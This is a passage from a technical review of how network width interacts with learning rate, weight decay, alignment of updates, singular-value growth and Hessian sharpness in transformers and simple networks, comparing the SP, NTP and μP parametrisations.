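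Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, avoid this by measuring the latest update and the weights separately. They define the alignment of an update as

‖ΔW X‖ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖X‖),

where X is a batch of inputs and all the norms are Frobenius norms. The alignment of the weights has the same form, with W in place of ΔW. The relative change in a layer's output is then the relative change in its weights multiplied by the alignment ratio, which is the update's alignment divided by the weights' alignment.

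μP assumes that the update's alignment doesn't depend on width and that the weights' alignment falls as 1/√n, as it does for random weights. The alignment ratio should therefore grow as √n, making it four times larger at a width of 2,048 than at 128. Kosson and colleagues trained networks with the LLaMA architecture, a common transformer design, at these widths for 20,000 steps. The ratio depended on width at the start, as μP predicts, but it soon fell to about 1 in both networks. The same happened without weight decay, the practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every step, and in image networks trained on ImageNet.

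### Why large batches weaken alignment

Kosson and colleagues trace this to batches that are large relative to the width n. When an update averages over B examples, each example's own gradient is fully aligned with its input and contributes a term proportional to n to the change in its output. The other B − 1 gradients interfere with this change. If the examples are unrelated, each interfering term is only about √n in size and has a random sign, so together they contribute about √(Bn). Interference therefore outweighs the example's own contribution by a factor of about √(B/n).

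In a transformer, every token counts as an example. The LLaMA runs used about a million tokens per batch, which makes the factor about 23 at width 2,048 and 90 at width 128. The update then behaves much like an unstructured random matrix, whose alignment by this measure is 1/√n.

Real gradients also share a common signal. For a simple model of a single neuron trained by gradient descent, Kosson and colleagues estimate the update's alignment as

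√(1/n + 1/B + φ/(1 + φ)),

where φ is the squared size of the signal divided by that of the noise in a single example's gradient. With φ = 0.1 and a million tokens, the alignment is 0.31 at width 128 and 0.30 at width 2,048, so width hardly matters. With φ = 0, it is 0.088 and 0.022, a fourfold difference. Examples tend to agree on the direction of improvement early in training and to agree less later. This would explain why μP's assumption holds at the start and then fails.

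The weights' alignment with the input also changes. As the updates accumulate, they outweigh the initial random matrix, and the weights become largely a sum of recent updates. If those updates are about as well aligned with the input as the latest one, the ratio between the weights' alignment and the latest update's alignment will be close to 1.

### Two definitions of alignment

Haas and colleagues came to a seemingly opposite conclusion. They use what they call a refined coordinate check, which splits the change in a layer's output since the start of training into two parts:

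ΔW x + W₀ Δx.

Here W₀ is the initial matrix, and ΔW is the total change in the weights so far. The first part is the effect of the layer's own learning, and the second is the effect of changes in earlier layers. The split can reveal a layer that has stopped learning. In one language model trained with Adam under SP, the output of the last normalisation layer changed by a similar amount at every width, but the contribution of that layer's own weights shrank as the model widened, so the change came mainly from earlier layers.

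They divide the length of ΔW x by the largest length that ΔW could produce from an input of the same size. For a square matrix, this means dividing by the spectral norm, whereas Kosson and colleagues divide by the Frobenius norm. In transformers trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, this alignment tended to decline during training but depended little on width. After about 2,000 batches, the exponents for its dependence on width were much closer to 0 than to −½.

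The two measures give very different results for the same matrix:

| Update to a square matrix | Frobenius alignment, n = 1,024 | Frobenius alignment, n = 16,384 | Spectral alignment, any width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank one, along the input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unstructured noise | 0.031 | 0.0078 | 0.5 |

A noise matrix of any width stretches a typical vector by half the matrix's spectral norm. Both perfectly aligned updates and pure noise would therefore give spectral alignment that stays constant with width. Constant spectral alignment supports using the spectral norm to judge how much the weight changes affect a layer's output, but it does not show how fast that norm grows with width at a given learning rate, which depends on the stable rank. For any single input, Frobenius alignment equals spectral alignment divided by the square root of the stable rank. The spectral and Frobenius results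 would be consistent if the stable rank of the updates grew with width.

Another difference is that Kosson and colleagues measure the change from a single step, while Haas and colleagues measure the total change since the start of training. Kosson and colleagues suggest that this may explain the disagreement. Over 2,000 steps, a component that is the same in every update grows 2,000-fold, while independent noise grows only about 45-fold. The total change could therefore be well aligned with the input even if each late step is mostly noise. The findings don't truly conflict, but neither paper reports how the stable rank of the updates varies with width in a language model, which would be the most direct test.

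### What the best learning rates suggest

The two assumptions about alignment also predict different learning rates. Everett and colleagues tested both rules for Adam on transformers with widths from 128 to 16,384 and up to 26.8 billion parameters. Each rule multiplies a base learning rate by a power of the width n, and under the right rule the best base rate should be the same at every width. With the full-alignment rule, the best base rate scaled as n to the power −0.05 for SP, −0.02 for NTP and −0.06 for μP, a fall of between 9% and 25% over a 128-fold increase in width. With the no-alignment rule, the exponents were between −0.58 and −0.69, a 17-fold to 28-fold fall over the same range. The best learning rates therefore fell roughly as 1/n, as full alignment predicts.

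The difference in final loss was less clear. For the largest models, the no-alignment rule gave slightly lower losses under μP (2.590 against 2.599) and NTP (2.581 against 2.591) but not under SP (2.575 against 2.572). The no-alignment rule had a clearer advantage with a version of Adam that multiplies each update by the typical size of the matrix's weights. Since the initial weights in an SP hidden layer shrink as 1/√n, a constant learning rate in this optimiser acts like a rate that shrinks as 1/√n in ordinary Adam, at least at first. Under SP with this optimiser, a constant rate gave a loss of 2.577, against 2.675 for the rule that assumes full alignment.

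Timing may explain why a 1/n rule works for ordinary Adam even if alignment is usually weak. Kosson and colleagues suggest that overly large updates do the most harm early in training, when alignment is still high, so this phase may determine the best learning rate. They think weight decay corrects the size of the updates later. Everett and colleagues used no weight decay in their main runs. Their batches held about 131,000 tokens, eight times the largest width, so the noise model would predict weak alignment late in those runs too. If this account is right, making a network sixteen times wider at a fixed Adam learning rate would increase the norm of each update about sixteenfold early in training, but perhaps only fourfold later.

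## The eigenvalues of weight matrices late in training

After enough training steps, the learning rate and weight decay set the size of a typical entry in a weight matrix, and the initial size has almost no effect. Patterns built up during training determine how far the largest singular value exceeds that of a random matrix with entries of the same size. The measurements below are singular values, the largest of which is an upper limit on the size of any eigenvalue.

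### Why the initial weights stop mattering

Each AdamW step adds an update to the weights, which tends to make them larger, and weight decay shrinks every entry by a small fraction. One step is

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηu,

where u is Adam's rescaled gradient. In this section, λ is the weight decay coefficient, not a curvature.

Let ρ be the root mean square of the entries of W. Adam's rescaling keeps the entries of u at a typical size of about 1. If the direction of u is unrelated to W, the two parts of the step are nearly perpendicular, so their squares add:

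new ρ² = (1 − ηλ)²ρ² + η².

Because ηλ is tiny, (1 − ηλ)² is almost exactly 1 − 2ηλ. Each step therefore removes 2ηλρ² from ρ² and adds η². The two balance when

ρ = √(η/(2λ)).

This formula, which Kosson and colleagues derive in the same way, includes neither the initial weights nor the width. They also show that the gap between ρ² and its final value shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1/(2ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is 5,000 steps, and the final value of ρ is 0.071. Under fan-in scaling, ρ starts at 0.031 for a width of 1,024 and at 0.0078 for a width of 16,384. After 20,000 steps, it is 0.070 at both widths.

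Without weight decay, ρ² grows by η² per step indefinitely. In the same example, the entries would reach about 0.14 at both widths after 20,000 steps. The updates alone would become much larger than the initial weights, and weight decay stops this growth.

The derivation assumes that updates are perpendicular to the weights. For plain gradients, this holds exactly if rescaling the matrix leaves the loss unchanged, for example because a normalisation layer follows it. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) note in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that this is only approximately true of many matrices in modern language models. The assumption also fails when gradients are similar from one step to the next. Kosson and colleagues found that real weights reach equilibrium sooner than the formula predicts.

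The evidence about the weights' final size is stronger. In *Learnable Multipliers*, Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026) fed AdamW random numbers in place of gradients, using the weight decay and learning-rate schedule of a real language model run. The norm of the real model's output matrix followed that of the random version almost exactly when weight decay was strong, and closely when it was weak. The training text therefore had little influence on the size of these weights. In a separate experiment with fixed learning rate and weight decay, the typical entry size stayed almost constant as they widened the model, apart from slight growth at very small widths.

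Released models fit the same pattern. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) found a correlation of 0.94 between √(η/λ) and the size of the trained weights in five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. However, the sample is small, and the learning rate changed along with model size.

### The largest singular value grows as the 0.75 power of width

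A matrix's spectral norm can vary even when the size of its entries is constant. The most direct measurements come from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*. They trained eight-layer models with the LLaMA architecture on web text and computed the singular values of the trained matrices. They also measured each layer's gain, the typical size of its output divided by that of its input.

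At a fixed width of 512, they varied η and λ. Doubling λ divided both the singular values and the gains by about √2, and raising η and λ by the same factor left both nearly unchanged. The whole spectrum therefore scales with √(η/λ), while its shape stays almost the same. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this shape settles early. In GPT-2 Small, each spectrum divided by its sum stopped changing much after about 1,000 steps, although the weights kept moving. The shape also settled early in LLaMA models with up to 2 billion parameters.

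Fan and colleagues then varied the width d from 256 to 2,048. They lowered the learning rate as 1/d, the μP rule, and tried several rules for weight decay. The largest singular values lined up across widths when λ grew as √d, which makes √(η/λ) fall as d^−0.75. If a fall of d^−0.75 is just enough to keep the largest singular value constant, then

largest singular value ∝ √(η/λ) · d^0.75.

The exponent of 0.75 lies halfway between the 0.5 of pure noise and the 1 of a rank-one matrix. A matrix with entries of size ρ and stable rank r has norm ρd/√r, so this exponent implies that r grows as √d. Widening a model sixteenfold would raise the stable rank of its weights fourfold, compared with sixteenfold for noise. Trained matrices therefore have more structure than noise, but the structure spreads over more directions as the model widens.

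The exponent is approximate. Fan and colleagues judged by eye which weight decay rule made the spectra match, because they thought no single number captured the size of a spectrum well. Their widths span only a factor of eight, and they warn that other architectures may give other exponents. They have no derivation for the exponent, but they saw the same alignment in a two-layer network trained on random inputs and random gradients. This suggests the exponent comes from the architecture and the optimiser and doesn't depend on patterns in language.

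The table applies the law to a sixteenfold widening. The last column gives the size of one update relative to the weights, which at equilibrium is η/ρ, or √(2ηλ).

| Settings as width grows | Typical entry | Largest singular value | Relative update |
|---|---|---|---|
| η and λ fixed | unchanged | 8 times larger | unchanged |
| η ∝ 1/d, λ fixed | 4 times smaller | 2 times larger | 4 times smaller |
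| η ∝ 1/d, λ ∝ √d | 8 times smaller | unchanged | 2 times smaller |
| η ∝ 1/d, λ ∝ d | 16 times smaller | 2 times smaller | unchanged |

The first row is the best evidence for the worry about eigenvalue growth. At fixed settings, the largest singular value (the spectral norm) grows eightfold, twice as much as for a random matrix with fixed entry size. The other rows show that this growth depends on the optimiser's settings, and that a wide model can have a smaller spectral norm than a narrow one.

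### Keeping the relative update constant

Fan and colleagues prefer the third row of the table, which keeps each layer's gain constant, while Kosson and colleagues argue for the fourth, which keeps the relative update constant. They reason that if a normalisation layer or a learnable multiplier can undo any rescaling of a matrix, an update's size matters only relative to the size of the weights it changes. Kosson and colleagues found that alignment barely depends on width for most of training, so equal relative updates to the weights should produce equal relative changes in a layer's output.

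They compared two ways of setting the weight decay λ when the learning rate η falls as 1/d. *Standard* weight decay keeps λ fixed, so ηλ falls as width grows. *Independent* weight decay raises λ in proportion to d, so ηλ stays constant. At every width, the models had 20 layers and trained on about 20 billion tokens. The table gives the best base learning rate, before dividing by the increase in width, and the validation loss it reached.

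| Width | Best rate, independent | Loss | Best rate, standard | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.008 | 4.030 | 0.008 | 4.032 |
| 256 | 0.008 | 3.607 | 0.016 | 3.597 |
| 512 | 0.016 | 3.263 | 0.032 | 3.258 |
| 1,024 | 0.008 | 2.991 | 0.032 | 2.989 |
| 2,048 | 0.008 | 2.801 | 0.064 | 2.798 |

With independent weight decay, the best learning rate at width 128 was also the best at width 2,048, a result known as learning-rate transfer. With standard weight decay, the best base rate rose eightfold, so a rate copied from the small model would have been far too low for the large one. When each model used its own best rate, the two methods reached almost the same loss, so the choice of weight decay affected how easily a good rate could be found but hardly affected how well the widest model could train.

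The two best runs at width 2,048 also had very different weights. The independent run used η = 0.0005 and λ = 1.6, and the standard run used η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The equilibrium formula gives typical entries of 0.0125 for the independent run and 0.14 for the standard run, an elevenfold difference. Fan and colleagues' first result implies that the singular values should differ by the same factor. But the losses differ by 0.003, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large weights in themselves make training hard.

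The learnable gains of the normalisation layers partly explain this. Kosson and colleagues varied η and λ at this width while holding ηλ at 0.0008, and the loss changed only slightly except at high learning rates, where training became unstable. The gains before the attention layers adjusted to cancel changes in the size of the query matrices, so the query vectors stayed the same size. Other parts of the network had no such correction, and the size of the attention blocks' outputs changed with the weight decay.

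### μP as a warm-up

Kosson and colleagues argue that lowering the learning rate as 1/d helps, even if the relative update should stay constant with width, because it acts like an extra learning-rate warmup on top of the one engineers already use. They compare a run with settings η and λ to one with η/16 and 16λ. The product is the same, so both runs end up with the same relative update. But they start from the same initial weights, so the second run's first updates are sixteen times smaller relative to those weights. Its relative updates catch up as its weights approach their smaller equilibrium size.

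To test this, they dropped the 1/d rule, kept λ at 0.1 and changed only the warmup. With the usual linear warmup over the first 10% of training, the best learning rate fell from 0.008 at width 128 to 0.004 at width 2,048. With a linear warmup over half of training, it fell from 0.016 to 0.004. When they multiplied the usual schedule by a factor that started at 1/16 for the widest model and rose exponentially to 1, the best rate stayed at 0.008. Training at high learning rates was still slightly less stable than under μP with independent weight decay, and the exponential warmup needed some tuning.

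This account fits the finding that alignment depends on width mainly at the start of training, the only time wide networks need smaller relative updates. Kosson and colleagues found that image networks didn't need the extra warmup for stability or transfer.

### How far the two recipes disagree

Both recipes lower the learning rate as 1/d and differ only in how fast they raise weight decay. Fan and colleagues measured singular values and gains, then checked that the best learning rate and weight decay stayed the same between widths 256 and 2,048 under their √d rule. Kosson and colleagues measured relative changes in weights and layer outputs, and then the best learning rates. Under the d^0.75 law, no weight decay rule keeps both the gain and the relative update constant when the learning rate falls as 1/d.

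The two approaches differ little in practice at the widths tested. Between 256 and 2,048, the √d rule lowers ηλ by a factor of 2.8, while independent weight decay leaves it unchanged. Kosson and colleagues' runs with standard weight decay suggest a decrease between the two. Because λ stayed at 0.1, the best learning rates in the table imply a best ηλ of 0.0008 up to width 512 and 0.0004 at the two largest widths. The best ηλ therefore halves as width grows sixteenfold, whereas the √d rule would predict a fourfold fall. The learning rates they tested were a factor of two apart, so these runs can't establish how the best ηλ scales with width.

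Fan and colleagues also found that, at fixed width, the best learning rate fell as they raised the weight decay, and that these pairs of settings gave almost identical losses. This agrees with Kosson and colleagues' view that the product of the learning rate and weight decay, ηλ, matters more than either setting alone. *GQA-μP* (2026) also derives a constant ηλ, by requiring the ratio between the sizes of the decay and gradient parts of an update to stay fixed as the model widens.

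Both teams trained every width for 20,000 steps, whereas developers usually train larger models for longer. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the number of steps grew roughly as the square of the width. With ηλ constant, the best learning rate fell as width grew. Making ηλ fall as 1/d² reduced this drift, but the loss curves then differed in shape between widths. Weight decay may hardly matter in short runs. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) reports no significant benefit from it over 2,000 steps, a run shorter than the 5,000-step timescale in the example above.

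### Letting the network learn its own scale

Weights settle at a predictable size at equilibrium, but that size may not suit the data. Velikanov and colleagues, who work on the Falcon language models, tested this by varying √(η/λ) for the output layer while holding ηλ fixed. When the layer had no learnable scale, the loss got worse at both extremes. When they multiplied the matrix by a single learnable number, the loss stayed stable across the range. The matrix still settled at its equilibrium norm, and the multiplier adjusted the layer's overall scale to suit the data.

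They then gave rows and columns of the weight matrices learnable multipliers and trained a half-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 30.80 to 32.01 with Adam. With Muon, an optimiser that makes all the singular values of an update equal, it rose from 31.88 to 32.98. The equilibrium norm is therefore not the best one, though some of the gain may come from letting individual units differ in scale. The multipliers can be folded into the weights after training, so they add no computation when the model is used.

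The multipliers also changed with width. With η and λ fixed, the output layer's multiplier shrank slightly more slowly than 1/d as the model widened, and the size of the output scores stayed stable. Without the multiplier, the layer would have amplified its input by a factor that grew slightly more slowly than d. The learned multiplier cancelled this growth, which engineers usually remove by hand.

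### Trained models of different sizes

If eigenvalue growth seriously hindered training in practice, it should be visible in released models. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, compared the singular values of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found no obvious differences between sizes. If anything, a smaller share of the singular values grew large in the 2.8-billion-parameter model than in the 410-million-parameter model.

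The d^0.75 law predicts only a small difference between these Pythia models. The smallest has a width of 768 and a peak learning rate of 0.0006, while the largest has a width of 2,560 and a peak rate of 0.00016. With equal weight decay, the increase in width alone would multiply the largest singular value by about 2.5, but the lower learning rate would cut it roughly in half, for a net rise of about 27%. The Pythia spectra are therefore weak evidence against the law, but they show that ordinary training choices can offset most of the growth.

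Differences between types of matrix are easier to see. Staats and colleagues compared the singular values of trained matrices from BERT, Pythia-410m and Llama-3.1-8B with the range that the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts for random matrices. In all three models, the query matrices had singular values far above that range, while those of the attention output matrices stayed much closer to it. Fan and colleagues' published spectra are for feed-forward matrices, so the exponent could be nearer 1 for query matrices and nearer 0.5 for attention output matrices.

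This structure is almost invisible in individual weights. Across 12 models from seven families, Ding found that the sizes of the entries in a typical feed-forward matrix had nearly the same distribution as those of a random Gaussian matrix.

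## Whether the loss is sharper in wider networks

Large weights make training harder mainly if they make the loss sharper. Sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, can grow, stay constant or shrink as a network widens, depending on the parametrisation. All three cases occur in a network small enough to solve by hand.

### A two-layer example

One example is a linear network with n hidden units and a single input fixed at 1. Hidden unit i multiplies the input by a weight aᵢ, and the output is f = a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ, where the bᵢ are the output weights. The loss is ½(f − y)², where y is the target.

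The Hessian of this loss has two parts. One is ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the output f with respect to the parameters. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is ‖g‖², which we call K. The other part is the error f − y multiplied by the second derivatives of f, so it vanishes when the network fits the target. K therefore equals the sharpness up to a correction that depends on the error. K is also the only entry of the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of dot products between the training examples' gradients, because there is only one example here.

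The slope of f with respect to aᵢ is bᵢ, and the slope with respect to bᵢ is aᵢ, so K = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖². Under SP, each aᵢ has variance 1 and each bᵢ has variance 1/n, so K ≈ n + 1. NTP gives all the weights variance 1 and divides the output by √n, which makes each slope √n times smaller and gives K ≈ (n + n)/n = 2. The mean-field form, which is equivalent to μP in a network with one hidden layer, divides the output by n instead. This gives K ≈ 2/n, but it also multiplies the learning rate by n.

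| Form | K | K at n = 1,024 | K at n = 16,384 | Learning rate | Learning rate × K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | n + 1 | 1,025 | 16,385 | η | η(n + 1) |
| NTP | 2 | 2 | 2 | η | 2η |
| Mean-field | 2/n | 0.0020 | 0.00012 | nη | 2η |

The error correction is much smaller than K in a wide SP or NTP network. In the mean-field form it is of the same order as K, and with a target of 1 it raises the initial sharpness to about 2.4/n.

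A gradient step multiplies the error by about 1 minus the last column, so that column determines whether training is stable. The mean-field network looks flatter as it widens, but its learning rate grows to match, so the largest stable η stays the same. The μP settings in the opening table describe the same network with a constant learning rate, and K is then 2. Both versions make identical predictions at every step. We therefore can't tell much about stability from raw sharpness unless we know how the learning rate changes with width. For this reason, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, multiply the Hessian by the same factor as the learning rate. We call the resulting sharpness the adjusted sharpness.

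All of the growth under SP comes from the output layer. The slope with respect to each output weight is aᵢ, which has a typical size of 1 however many units there are, so the n squared slopes add up to n. The slopes with respect to the first layer are smaller, about 1/√n each, and their squares add up to only 1. If we divide the output layer's learning rate by n, a step multiplies the error by about

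1 − η(‖b‖² + ‖a‖²/n) ≈ 1 − 2η,

and the largest stable η rises from 2/(n + 1) to about 1. This single change turns SP into NTP exactly in this network. Whether a wider network is sharper therefore has no answer until the parametrisation is fixed.

### From weight norms to curvature

Since a and b are a single column and a single row, their lengths are also their spectral norms. K is therefore the sum of the squared spectral norms of the two weight matrices. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, prove a general version for two-layer linear networks with any number of inputs and outputs. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, the largest eigenvalue of the error-free part of the Hessian is proportional to

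‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖².

For other inputs, this sum is an upper limit. On three image datasets, the formula approximated the measured sharpness more closely as training progressed. In deeper linear networks whose layers share the same singular values, sharpness scales roughly as the spectral norm to the power 2(L − 1), where L is the number of layers. Doubling the norm of every matrix in a four-layer network would make the loss about 64 times sharper.

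So in linear networks, large weights do imply a sharp loss. In a transformer, this relationship can reverse. If a normalisation layer cancels the scale of a matrix, doubling the matrix halves the relative size of any fixed change to its entries, so the slopes of the loss with respect to those entries halve and the curvature falls to a quarter. This helps explain why Kosson and colleagues' models reached almost the same loss with very different weight sizes.

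The formula also shows how the data affects the growth under SP. For a network with 3,072 inputs, the number in a small colour image, and ten outputs, the random-matrix norms from earlier give a sum of squares of about 3.7 at a width of 1,024 and 12 at 16,384. Sharpness rises only about threefold for a sixteenfold increase in width, because the examples spread over thousands of directions and no single direction in weight space affects them all. Real images share much more structure than these examples, so sharpness should grow faster when a network is trained on them.

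### Deep networks at initialisation

In *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) worked out how curvature depends on width in deep networks with random weights. They studied the Fisher information matrix, which for a squared loss is the average of ggᵀ over the training examples and outputs, where g is the gradient of an output with respect to the parameters. The matrix measures how much the outputs change when the parameters change, and it equals the Hessian once the network fits the data perfectly.

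Their networks are fully connected, with weight variances of order 1/n as in SP, a fixed number of outputs, and inputs that grow along with the hidden layers. As the width n becomes large, the mean eigenvalue shrinks as 1/n, and the largest grows in proportion to n. The number of eigenvalues grows as n², so their sum grows only in proportion to n. The number above any fixed positive threshold therefore grows at most in proportion to n, and nearly all the eigenvalues are close to zero in wide networks.

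Experiments with 100 random initialisations of tanh, ReLU and linear networks closely matched these predictions at large widths. The loss of a wide SP network is therefore almost flat in most directions and very steep in a few. The flat directions aren't a problem in themselves, since moving the weights along them hardly changes the outputs. The steep ones imply a stability limit proportional to 1/n.

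The formula for the largest eigenvalue has one term that measures how similar the gradients of the output are across examples. If the same weight changes would raise the output for different examples, their contributions add up in one direction. The other term comes from each example on its own and shrinks as the dataset grows. The result doesn't cover networks that have no bias terms and use an odd activation function such as tanh, because the similarity term is then zero and the largest eigenvalue depends on smaller terms.

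In these networks, both the hidden layers and the output layer contribute to the growth. Each layer's contribution to the sum of eigenvalues depends on the squared length of its input times the squared length of the derivatives passed back through it. Under SP, the squared length of the derivatives stays constant, while the squared length of a vector from n hidden units grows in proportion to n. NTP removes the growth by dividing the effective learning rate by n in exactly the layers that take hidden units as input.

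The Fisher matrix leaves out the part of the Hessian that depends on the error, which can be substantial before training. Iyer, Hanin and Rolnick (2023), in *Maximal Initial Learning Rates in Deep ReLU Networks*, include both parts. For networks with a squared loss and He initialisation, they calculate that the average sum of the Hessian's squared entries is a constant times (depth × width)² plus smaller terms. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so the average sharpness is at most of order depth × width.

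That is only an upper limit, but they also measured networks with 5 to 30 layers on two image datasets and found that 2 divided by the initial sharpness fell as a power of depth × width once that product was large enough. Depth matters as much as width in this bound, so a model twice as wide and twice as deep has a limit four times as high. Comparing small models with large ones could easily lead researchers to attribute an effect of depth to width.

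### Progressive sharpening

Sharpness usually changes soon after training begins, so its initial value matters less. Cohen and colleagues found that gradient descent tends to keep raising sharpness while it is below the stability limit of 2/η, a tendency they call progressive sharpening. In one image network, trained with steps small enough to avoid instability, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228.

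The two-layer example has a simple version of this effect. Noci and colleagues derive exact equations for how such networks change in one step. With one input, and with r for the error f − y, they reduce to

new r = r(1 − ηK + cη²fr)

new K = K − 4cηfr + cη²Kr².

K is the adjusted value, so it starts near n + 1 for SP and near 2 for the other two forms. The constant c is 1 for SP and the mean-field form and 1/n for NTP. If the target is positive and the output is rising towards it, f is positive and r is negative, so the term −4cηfr raises K at every step. With very small steps, K² − 4cf² stays constant. If the output starts at 0, K therefore ends at √(K₀² + 4cy²), where K₀ is its initial value. The error is then zero, so K equals the adjusted sharpness. The table uses y = 3.

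| Form | Initial K, n = 16 | Final K, n = 16 | Initial K, n = 1,024 | Final K, n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 17 | 18.0 | 1,025 | 1,025.0 |
| NTP | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Mean-field (μP) | 2 | 6.3 | 2 | 6.3 |

Under NTP, sharpening fades as width grows because K depends on the hidden features, which stop changing. Under μP, the features keep changing at every width, so the loss sharpens by the same factor regardless of width. SP follows the same equations as μP, but its initial K grows with n, and the increase during training is tiny by comparison.

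Cohen and colleagues measured the effect of width directly by training networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units on 5,000 small images, with five random initialisations per width. They followed the gradient almost continuously, instead of taking ordinary steps, to prevent instability from affecting the comparison. Under NTP, wider networks reached a lower peak sharpness, and their sharpness rose less relative to its initial value, as the theory predicts. Under SP, peak sharpness also tended to fall with width, although the pattern was unclear between 512 and 1,024 units.

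The SP result is compatible with the finding that initial sharpness grows with width, but only over a limited range of widths. The peak can fall while the initial value rises, but it can never be lower than the initial value, so if initial sharpness keeps growing, the peak must eventually grow too. Widths up to 1,024 may be too small to show this.

In the same experiments, the loss sharpened more in deeper networks and on larger datasets. Since developers usually add layers and data along with width, the loss could sharpen more in a large model than in a small one even if width alone reduces sharpening.

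### The edge of stability and the catapult effect

At the edge of stability, sharpness stops rising at about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. To test whether the learning rate sets this limit, Cohen and colleagues trained a network at η = 2/200 until its sharpness settled near 200, then lowered the rate to 2/300. Sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped near 300.

The edge of stability makes sharpness hard to compare across widths. If a narrow and a wide network both reach it at the same learning rate η, both will have a sharpness of about 2/η, even if their sharpness would otherwise have differed. Equal sharpness then mainly reflects the shared learning rate.

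Training can also start above the limit and recover, through what Lewkowycz and colleagues named the catapult mechanism in 2020. In the two-layer example, set the target to zero, so that r = f. The second equation becomes

new K = K − cηf²(4 − ηK).

If ηK is between 2 and 4, the error grows at first because each step overshoots. But K falls at every step, and falls faster as the error grows. Once ηK is below 2, the error can shrink again.

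For example, an NTP network with n = 100 that starts at K = 2 and f = 1 has a learning rate limit of 2/K = 1. At a learning rate of 1.5, its output over five steps goes 1, −1.98, 3.74, −5.88, 4.47, 0.22, while K falls from 2 to 0.16. The loss rises about 35-fold before it falls sharply, and the network ends up in a much flatter region. Iyer and colleagues note that Lewkowycz and colleagues found a limit of 4/K both in theory and in experiments on simple linear networks, and other values for other networks.

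Width affects how severe this is. Under NTP, the term that lowers K is divided by n, so the output must grow to roughly √n before K changes much. √n is about 10 in this example and 128 at a width of 16,384. Under μP, the corresponding term doesn't shrink with width.

Kalra and Barkeshli mapped this early phase across learning rates, depths and widths in 2023. Sharpness often falls at the start of training even without instability, and they found that the learning rate needed to make the loss rise can then be as high as 40 divided by the sharpness, twenty times the classical limit. Iyer and colleagues saw such a drop in networks with He initialisation, even when the learning rate was well below 2 divided by the initial sharpness. The high initial sharpness of wide SP networks therefore does not reliably predict the learning rates at which they can be trained, and the rates that Iyer and colleagues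 measured were above the classical limit.

### Sharpness across widths under μP

The closest match between theory and experiment comes from Noci and colleagues, who compared full training runs at different widths. Their main example is a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs (passes through the data). Its width is the number of filters in a layer.

Under μP, the adjusted sharpness followed almost the same path at every width, rising early in training and then staying near 2/η. Under NTP, it was lower in wider networks, and the widest sharpened least. Under SP with a fixed learning rate, networks started with high curvature, and their sharpness then followed different paths at different widths. A warmup over the first 1,000 or 2,000 steps helped SP networks reach the edge of stability and made the best learning rate more consistent across widths. This suggests that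 much of the difficulty with SP comes from its initialisation, as in the two-layer example.

Noci and colleagues call a quantity super consistent if it is close to its infinite-width value at realistic widths and stays close as training continues. To test this, they used a network of width 4,096 as a stand-in for infinite width and measured the gap between it and narrower networks during training. They fitted this gap to a power law, t^β, where t is training time. A larger β means the gap grows faster.

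For the loss, β was above 0.6, so doubling the training time increased the gap by at least half. For the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel, β was about 2, so the gap roughly quadrupled, but the gap in sharpness shrank towards zero. Wider networks reached lower losses, so they trained faster even though the steepest curvature of the loss was the same.

The kernel's largest eigenvalue comes to differ across widths while sharpness does not, even though K is nearly the same as the sharpness in the two-layer example. Noci and colleagues attribute this to the edge of stability. Progressive sharpening raises sharpness to the limit and instability lowers it again, so networks of every width settle at the same sharpness even if their kernels differ.

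The agreement between widths is therefore less surprising, because the learning rate imposes it for much of training. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because wide NTP networks face the same limit and don't reach it. Noci and colleagues also found that, under a version of μP extended to depth, networks of different depths had nearly the same sharpness even when the deeper ones stayed below the limit.

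The result also held for residual networks trained on Tiny ImageNet and for a two-layer transformer trained with Adam on Wikipedia text. Changing the batch size between 128 and 512 made little difference to the agreement between widths.

Smaller eigenvalues of the Hessian were less consistent than the largest one, and they levelled off at lower values in narrow networks. A wide network may therefore have more directions with substantial curvature, even though its maximum curvature is no greater.

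The other exception came late in training, when sharpness dropped earlier in wider networks because they fit the data faster. This shifted the best learning rate slightly. The drop occurs because the curvature of the cross-entropy loss, the standard choice for classifiers and language models, depends on how confident the predictions are. For two classes, the curvature includes a factor of p(1 − p), where p is the probability assigned to the correct answer. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so sharpness drops once a network fits its training data well. Data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, delayed the drop. The drop probably matters less for language models, which rarely become so confident about most of their training text.

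### Width and the flattest solutions

A wide network might start out sharper than a narrow one and still have solutions that are just as flat. In the two-layer example under SP, every perfect fit satisfies a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ = y. The sharpness at such a point is ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², which has a minimum of 2|y| for any width n. It reaches this minimum when the two layers are balanced, with each aᵢ equal to bᵢ (or to −bᵢ if y is negative).

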